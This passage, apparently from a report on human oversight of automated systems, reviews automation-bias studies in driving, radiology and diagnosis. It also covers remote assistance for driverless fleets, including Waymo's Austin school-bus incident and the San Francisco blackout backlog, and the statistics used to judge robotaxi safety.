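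A drop in escalated warnings may mean that drivers have learned how much inattention the system allows, so a company that counted only those warnings could mistake the drop for growing attentiveness. The study was small and used an older Tesla that monitored the steering wheel, so drivers might form different habits with a good camera. Still, the study shows that a reminder can change behaviour quickly, which is encouraging if designers can tie the reminder to a better measure of attention.

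### What happens when the expert sees a wrong answer

Expert reviewers follow bad advice surprisingly often, even though they usually have more time than a driver and know enough to recognise it, unlike the members of the public who asked chatbots about symptoms.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a category on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

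| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference to accuracy. When they were wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. An employer that tested its staff only on correct suggestions would therefore wrongly conclude that beginners review as well as experts.

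The right-hand column is close to a catch rate, though probably a little low, because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but then picked another wrong category would count as a failure. In the earlier example of a $20 review, the operator broke even at a catch rate of 20%, about what the inexperienced radiologists achieved. Wrong suggestions were much more common in the experiment than a hospital would tolerate from a real product, which might have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual. If so, they would catch fewer errors in practice than they did in the experiment.

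Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors given flawed advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

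That average includes three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the flawed advice affected only the cases it appeared in, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The doctors didn't have to use the advice, and their training had warned them about errors, so a warning alone is evidently weak protection. They weren't seeing real patients, though, and talking with a patient might have revealed some of the errors.

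A reviewer also has to be able to do the job without the machine, and Bainbridge's prediction about lost practice has some recent support. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the software was introduced and 22.4% after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

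This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The two periods involved different patients, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second, which could have left the doctors tired or rushed. A fall of six percentage points within months is large enough to take seriously, but another team should repeat the study with a comparison group that never used the software. Even if the effect is real, a hospital would have to weigh it against the extra growths doctors find when the software is on.

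### Can a human reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human reviewers can do harm. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that most assume people can do this, although the evidence suggests they usually can't. The requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt an algorithm that it couldn't otherwise defend by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and it can blame that official when something goes wrong.

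Liu and Xu see the connection between oversight and blame more favourably, arguing that human control provides a clear basis for assigning responsibility because a supervisor who took reasonable steps can prove it. Their argument holds for a supervisor who had the time and information to intervene. Green's objection applies to everyone else, such as a clerk who must approve 300 decisions a day and becomes responsible for all of them.

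The usual reply is that the studies show that badly designed review fails. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software sent the riskiest images to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and did 44% fewer readings. The trial didn't measure how often they caught the software's errors, but the arrangement as a whole worked better than having two radiologists read every mammogram.

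This reply shows that people and AI can work well together, which is consistent with Green's argument. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works and to let the public review that evidence. The Swedish programme could meet this requirement. Most of the policies he examined didn't include it, and neither does the EU AI Act.

The remaining disagreement is about what to do when there is no evidence on whether reviewers catch the system's errors. Green would stop the agency from using the system, while someone who thinks a poor check is better than none would allow it with a reviewer. Green has the better case if the agency would not use the system without a reviewer, because adding one then exposes people to the system's errors. If the agency would use the system anyway, even a reviewer who catches 20% of the errors prevents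 some harm.

### What raises the catch rate

Reviewers can record their own answer before seeing the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, but participants disliked the ones that worked best. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a drawback in an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to an answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

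If the AI is usually right, it may matter little whether reviewers see its opinion before or after forming their own. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to one of these two orders or to conventional resources. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups could have been chance. Forming an opinion first is therefore most useful where missing an error is much worse than rejecting good advice. It also keeps reviewers in practice, which might limit the loss of skill that the Polish study suggests, though nobody seems to have tested that. However, it takes longer, and drivers can't do it at all.

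An operator can **plant test errors** among an AI's real outputs, as long as the software reveals each one before anyone acts on it. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and reveals them to the screener afterwards. Reviewers then see errors more often, and the operator can measure the share they catch. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%, provided the planted errors resemble real ones.

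The evidence that planting errors improves performance is encouraging but indirect. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some trainees experience failures of an automatic diagnostic aid and only told others that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked its advice more thoroughly, but some people still followed a wrong diagnosis. Developers can't plant errors in a car on a public road, so drivers would have to practise in a simulator or on a test track.

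**Limits on workload.** Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. Similarly, *The vigilance decrement* describes people responding more slowly during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improving after an interruption. The number of alerts also matters. In a study of American primary care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that the odds of accepting a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. This is a correlation, and visits with more reminders may differ in other ways.

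American law limits laboratory staff who screen cervical smears by eye to 100 slides a day. A hospital could set a similar limit for reviews of AI output, but it would have to find the right number itself by planting errors at different workloads and noting when reviewers start to catch a smaller share of them.

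## Supervising driverless fleets from a distance

A remote assistant waits for a car to signal that it needs help, so the fading attention that Mackworth measured is less of a problem than it is for the driver of a Level 2 car. But the software has to detect when it needs help, and an assistant has to be free to give it.

### From question to answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains how the company's remote assistance works. A typical exchange has four steps:

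1. The car meets something its software can't interpret with confidence, such as traffic cones in an odd pattern. It usually slows down or stops.
2. It sends a question, such as which lane the cones close, with live video from its outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected.
3. A person, whom Waymo calls an agent, looks at the scene and can rewind the video. The agent then answers the question, tells the car which lane to use or suggests a path.
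4. The software checks the advice against what the sensors detect at that moment, and the car follows it, waits or rejects it.

Other companies use similar systems. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes Aurora's system for its driverless trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's robotaxis propose a plan that a person can approve or replace.

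In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about this work in 2026, Waymo adds that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The software keeps working on the problem in the meantime and usually solves it before the agent replies. After replying, the agent becomes available to any other car. Waymo also points to a video in which a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

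### Advice and remote driving

Most of these companies say they never allow remote driving, but Tesla does. According to Tesla's letter, its staff may take direct control as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph.

Waymo has a much more limited tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to roll forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

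If a company refuses to drive its cars remotely, somebody on the spot may have to move them. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who found a Waymo blocking the way. He scanned a code on its side to reach the company, got in after about 30 seconds and then needed almost a minute to switch off the software and drive the car into a garage. The whole episode lasted under three minutes, but it presumably kept him from more urgent work. Tesla argues that remote driving avoids this wait. However, a remote driver has to react to slightly delayed video.

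Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car asking a person for help isn't really in autonomous mode at that moment. SAE International's definitions contradict this, because they don't count advice as driving. But he has a point about safety. If a car will act on a wrong answer, the person who gives the answer is part of what keeps it safe, whatever the company calls the job.

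### What the staffing and delay figures mean

According to Waymo, about 70 of its agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that by November Waymo was recalling more than 4,400 cars. With the same 70 agents, the ratio would have risen to about 63 cars per agent.

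An assessor can't tell from either ratio whether there are enough people. Some of the cars are parked or charging, and the 70 include the senior team that deals with collisions and the police. The amount of driving is a better starting point. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, which is about 340 miles of driving every hour for each agent on duty. If an answer took 30 seconds of an agent's time, each agent could give 120 an hour, and the agents could keep up only if the cars needed an answer less than once every 2.8 miles, on average. If the cars needed one every 50 miles, each agent would be busy for less than four minutes an hour. Waymo doesn't publish the frequency, so outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity it has.

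The delay, or latency, is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), a car covers

15.6 × 0.15 = 2.3 metres, or 15.6 × 0.25 = 3.9 metres

in that time. A remote driver would have to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to travel back. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the car would move almost 8 metres before the person's own reaction time even counted. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the same round trip would take the car a little over 2 metres, which is a good reason to have the limit.

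Delay matters much less when a car is stopped, because the car covers no distance while it waits, but the scene can still change. If an answer from the remote operator takes five seconds, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second can cover 7 metres. A network delay of 250 milliseconds accounts for only about 35 centimetres of this, since the operator spends most of the wait looking and deciding. The car therefore has to check the path again before it moves, however fast the connection is.

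### What seven companies told a senator

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often people intervene remotely, where they work, what qualifications they have and how long signals take to reach them. His staff then asked follow-up questions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, sets out the results. The table draws on that paper and the companies' letters.

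| Company | Where its remote staff work | Delay it reported | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | None | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | None | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
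| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Only Waymo had staff overseas, who made up about half of its agents. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one. No federal standard covers this work. Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing a bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

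Markey's office relied on what the companies chose to write, so its report is better evidence of what they won't reveal than of how well they do the work. The report also overstates the importance of delays. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The 100-millisecond difference between Waymo's centres is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to reply.

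Waymo replied that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the software resolves most of them without human help and sometimes sends one when the car could have proceeded. It added that requests per mile have fallen over time, and that publishing the figures would help competitors. The first argument is partly right. A car that often requests help may be safer than one that never does and proceeds when it shouldn't, and ranking companies by number of requests could lead them to make their cars request help less often.

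But Markey had also asked what share of the exchanges changed what the car was going to do. Waymo withheld that figure too, though it wouldn't have the same problem. An assessor needs both figures, along with the share of wrong answers, to estimate how often a person's mistake could affect how a car drives. Commercial secrecy is a reason to give them to a regulator in confidence. Motional came closest to answering. It wrote that the share of its remote exchanges involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%, but without the total number of exchanges, this doesn't show whether people now intervene less.

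Every company also gave an assurance that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. By then, a Waymo in Texas had already followed some.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary but gives a clear sequence of events. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop for these signals on a road like this one.

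A Waymo with nobody aboard, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

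This happened about a month after Waymo had recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses.

Markey's report suggests that the agent may have lacked an American licence or seen an outdated picture. Neither explanation fits well, because the agent was in Michigan and the stop arms were out both before and after the answer, so a picture that was a second or two old would have shown them too. The NTSB hasn't said why the agent answered "No", so the following explanations are guesses. The agent was asked in a single question whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could have been an answer to either part. Four cars driving past may have made the bus look inactive. Waymo also judges its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests, which could encourage hasty replies.

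The structure of the check is easier to criticise, because the agent could only confirm or undo a correct decision the car had already made. In the earlier examples, a reviewer could stop the machine's error. A wrong "Yes" would have kept the car waiting a little longer, whereas the agent's wrong "No" sent it past children who might have been about to cross.

Even a very accurate agent would make this mistake fairly often. Suppose Waymo's cars stop and ask about 1,000 school buses, of which 950 have their signals on, and agents answer correctly 99% of the time. Agents will wrongly answer "No" for 9.5 of the 950 active buses and rightly answer "No" for 49.5 of the other 50. About one "No" in six is therefore wrong, even though agents get only 1% of all answers wrong, because the cars ask mostly about buses they should stop for.

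Under the rule for Watson's threshold, if wrongly passing a bus does 1,000 times as much harm as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are off is above 99.9%. After this agent answers "No", that chance is only 84%. If the cars waited for every bus to leave or fold in its stop arms, they would lose about a minute on each of 50 occasions and pass no active buses.

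The software's ability to reject advice was little help in Austin. It works when the advice conflicts with something the sensors can detect, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. But the road ahead was apparently clear, and the car had requested help because its software could not interpret the signals confidently, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The companies' assurance probably holds for collisions with visible objects, but it is much weaker for the questions where the car most depends on a person.

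### When many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a surge of these requests created a backlog.

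Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission the details in a filing that January. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars managed well for some hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose far above normal and replies slowed down. Some cars waited for replies at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the cars in the affected area stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer, unable to proceed without help. Only 829 cars were in the area, so many must have stopped more than once, but the Star and others reported nearly 1,600 frozen cars. The count also includes some ordinary traffic delays. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo had at first withheld the number of stops as confidential.

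The city's emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its line for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. After a hearing in March, the city's transportation authority reported that stopped Waymos had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire (SFCTA, 2026).

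To see how such a backlog builds up, suppose 20 agents answer questions about dark signals and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 40 questions a minute.

| Requests per minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 25 | Almost every car gets an agent at once |
| 38 | The average wait is about 23 seconds, because requests arrive unevenly |
| 50 | The queue grows by 10 cars every minute |

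At 50 requests a minute, 550 cars would be waiting after 55 minutes, which is how long Waymo took to suspend its service after the surge began. The last car in the queue would wait almost 14 minutes. If requests then fell back to 25 a minute, the agents would need another 37 minutes to clear the queue. If the operator had stopped the surge after 10 minutes, 100 cars would have been waiting, and the agents could have cleared them in about seven minutes. A real queue grows less steadily, because some cars solve the problem themselves and stopped cars block others, which may then request help too.

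The minimum number of agents needed to keep up is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes, here 50 × 0.5 = 25, so the example operator was only five agents short. As with the hospital alarms that all fail on the same day, planning for the average isn't enough. One agent may be able to cover forty-three cars when their problems are unrelated, but far fewer when many cars have the same problem at once.

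Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is fair, since Waymo kept sending cars into the blackout for hours, but the software contributed by sending agents so many queries. Waymo has since begun alerting its staff when queries about dark signals suddenly rise, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send queries less often. This is cheaper than hiring agents for a rare event, but cars also cross more dark junctions without an agent's check. Whether that is safe depends on how often agents had been right to stop cars, which Waymo hasn't disclosed.

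In the traffic jams on 4 July 2026, the bottleneck was instead getting tow trucks to stranded cars. More than 100,000 people had come to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. Over 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and others blocked travel lanes, trapping public shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Waymo had prepared by placing an employee in the city's emergency centre and having a team that could move stuck cars by hand. But several cars ran out of battery, and the tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic. The Star reported that the cars weren't cleared for two hours.

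More remote agents would have done little to help a car with a flat battery. An operator planning for emergencies therefore has to account for drivers, tow trucks and battery charge as well as remote agents. Stanford CIS, a law school centre on technology, has published a call for such planning that also covers a loss of wireless communications, when no agent could reach the cars.

### What an assessor should demand

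Before asking how many cars each agent supervises, an assessor should ask how many requests arrive in the busiest ten minutes, how long each takes to handle and how long cars wait in the slowest 1% of cases, with separate figures for each type of request. The operator should then run a drill in which half the cars in one city send a request within a few minutes. According to its letter, Zoox has a sensible response to overload: it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people or takes robotaxis out of service. The assessor should ask how long the queue must be before this happens, and whether it happens automatically or depends on a manager noticing.

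The same drill should include calls from the police and fire services, since their hotline can fail at the same time as other systems. A bill in Congress, written by Kevin Mullin, would require companies to staff such a hotline. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reports that San Francisco's mayor appeared with Mullin to support the bill.

Every car also needs a limit on how long it waits for an agent to answer. Waymo told Markey that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with an agent. On the night of the power cut, most of them presumably still had contact but were queuing for an answer, and some waited at junctions. A car at a junction that has had no answer after, say, a minute should leave if it can do so safely, whether the connection has failed or the agents are busy.

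The share of wrong answers agents give is the most useful evidence of how well their training works. Waymo retrains and recertifies its agents every six months, suspends those who make mistakes until they have retrained, and passed an outside audit in 2025. The auditor compared the programme with an industry consortium's best-practice document. Aurora says it led the consortium's work on that document. The audit shows that Waymo follows a recognised procedure, but Waymo's letter gives no error rate. An operator can measure the error rate by planting test scenes in the agents' work, as it could for expert reviewers. The scenes should include school buses with their signals on and off, seen through rain, glare and passing traffic.

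The results could also show how long agents should work. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Neither company gives evidence that its schedule suits this job. If agents make more errors after the eighth hour, for example, a 12-hour shift is too long.

To test whether a car can refuse bad advice, an assessor should have remote agents deliberately give it wrong answers on a closed track. One agent should suggest a path that goes through a dummy pedestrian, and another should say that a school bus with its arms out is inactive. A car that refuses the unsafe path may well accept the wrong answer about the bus. To reduce this risk, the developer should let any agent make a car more cautious, but require evidence beyond one agent's answer before releasing it from a stop at a school bus or railway crossing. That evidence could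 be sensor readings showing that the bus's arms have folded, since a second agent looking at the same poor video might well repeat the mistake.

None of this helps if the car doesn't request help. Koopman told The Star that driverless cars struggle to recognise unfamiliar situations and tend to be overconfident in them. When a Waymo drove through a freeway work zone in May 2026, a passenger pressed the support button, but he said nobody answered until the car had left the freeway. An assessor should review the operator's crashes and near misses and count how many times the car had requested help beforehand. If it rarely had, hiring more agents won't make much difference.

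## Measuring whether the system is safe enough

A claim that a system is safe is a claim about its rate of harm, such as deaths per mile or injuries per question. To check it, an assessor needs to know how much people have used the system, how much harm followed, and how much harm would have happened without it. Outsiders can estimate all three for Waymo's cars, but nobody can for chatbots that answer health questions.

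### What a record with no deaths can prove

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and its true death rate is r per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, so the chance of driving all n miles without one is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

If r were high, a clean record would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any r that would give the fleet less than a 5% chance of its record. At that limit,

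e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If a driverless car travels n miles without a death, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 3/n per mile. After a million miles without a death, the rate could still be as high as three per million miles, about 275 times the rate for American drivers.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used this reasoning to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet with no deaths would need

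n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after two, about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock found that it takes much longer to show that the cars are better than people.

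| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a record with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

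At Waymo's pace of four million miles a week, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months and driving 11 billion takes more than 50 years. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. If the cars halved the death rate, one to two billion miles would probably be enough, which is five to ten years of driving.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations and staged tests, followed by pilot programmes on public roads, and expected some uncertainty to remain even then. Waymo has now driven roughly their minimum distance, but largely by running a commercial service, so much of the evidence came from exposing the public to the risk being measured.

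The 3/n rule gives an upper bound, which people can mistake for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds to be cautious can backfire in later calculations, and they recommend including what is already known about the risk. For a car, that could include simulations and track tests. But this information usually comes from the developer, which has an interest in the result.

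The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If people detect only a share d of harms, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). If they detect one harm in ten, the system needs ten times as much use to support the same claim.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

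Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and that Waymo had three. The results for individual cities on the company's data page also add up to three, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

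Three is a small number, so luck could have affected it a lot. Rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when the long-run average is known. Waymo would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer serious crashes if its true average over this distance were 8.8, and a 2.5% chance of three or more if it were 0.6. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or from 1% to 15% of the 58 expected, which is a reduction of between about 85% and 99%. This range does not account for errors in the 58.

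Those errors would have to be large to change the conclusion. If the true number for human drivers were 29 instead of 58, the reduction would still be at least 70%. The interval would include no improvement only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

The count of three could also be too low. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count would double and the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

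The percentage has risen with each update this year, to 92% in March (Waymo, 2026) and 94% in June (Waymo, 2026). All three figures are consistent with the same three crashes, so the apparent improvement comes from about 100 million further miles without a serious crash. That is good news, but it doesn't show that the newest software is better than the old.

Waymo's total combines all its software releases, so it is weak evidence about any single version. Suppose Waymo installs an update and the fleet drives 16 million miles over the next four weeks without a serious crash. By the 3/n rule, the new version's rate could still be as high as 0.19 serious crashes per million miles, just below the human benchmark of 0.21. Those four weeks would barely show that the update was no worse than an average driver. Waymo acknowledges that dividing the miles weakens the statistics, and it relies on separate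 tests before each release.

### How to build a human driver for comparison

The 58 expected crashes depend on choices that Waymo's researchers made in four steps:

1. They took police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Freeways are left out on both sides.
2. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars, so the driver's rate is the right one to compare. Nationally, the choice nearly doubles the human rate, from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles in 2022.
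3. They raised the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32% of these to the police. They made no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.
4. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

Adjusting the human benchmark for where a fleet drives can change the result a great deal. Suppose drivers in a city have one crash per million miles in the quiet half and four in the busy half, and drive equally in both. The city average is 2.5. A fleet that does 90% of its driving in the busy half should be compared with a benchmark of 3.7, and one that does 90% in the quiet half with a benchmark of only 1.3. Without the adjustment, a company could improve its statistics by choosing easier streets.

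Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes after adjusting for unreported injuries. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Driverless Future criticises Kalra and Paddock's RAND calculation for using deaths per mile, because one crash can kill several people for reasons unrelated to how reliable the driver is. Their figure of 275 million miles is therefore a guide to the scale of the task, and the exact threshold would change with the unit of measurement.

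### Waymo's critics and its replies

An obvious worry is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender of Waymo's record who concedes that the analysis would be "more credible if it didn't come from Waymo", but adds that others could have used the public data and hadn't. The IIHS has since done so in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024.

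The study covers 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. A Poisson interval on the 64 crashes gives a reduction of about 60% to 76%. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

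The results varied more by city. The IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but quoting only one would be misleading.

The IIHS study is also only partly independent, because the companies supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions. The wording of those descriptions can affect how a crash is classified. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify thousands of them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way from the company's account.

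Another problem is that an empty car has no occupants who could be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. People were hurt in 28% of police-reportable crashes of driverless cars and 66% of those of human-driven cars. When only occupied driverless cars were counted, the 28% rose to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer because empty seats can't explain the drop in airbag deployments.

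Waymo's estimate of how many people it has spared from injury is weaker than its crash statistics. In September, it announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. This assumes that an average human would otherwise have driven every mile that Waymo's cars drove, but some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between rides. With injury crashes 82% lower, each Waymo mile carries 18% of the human risk, so the service reduces injuries only if more than 18% of its miles replace human driving. That is very probably true, but fewer than 841 people were spared if the share is below 100%.

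The claim is also limited because the comparison doesn't cover freeways or driving in snow. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Waymo says that local data and the weighting by area account for many of these differences, but it doesn't claim that they account for all of them.

The company agrees with its critics that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. It includes fatal crashes in the "serious injury or worse" category. It also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they test the software on crashes that people cause. Software can also injure people in ways a human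 driver probably wouldn't, as the Cruise car did when it dragged a pedestrian.

Crash rates miss some harm. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them, to be consistent with police records. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. Passing a stopped school bus or delaying an ambulance doesn't raise the crash rate unless there is a collision. Regulators need to count these events separately and divide each count by a relevant total, such as the number of school buses encountered.

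Much of the public disagreement comes from treating one company as the whole industry. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answers that we don't know, while The Argument says we absolutely do. The Argument has a much stronger case on injuries on surface streets in Waymo's established cities, but Bloomberg is still right that we don't know about deaths, freeways or other companies' cars.

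### Why Tesla's figures are hard to compare

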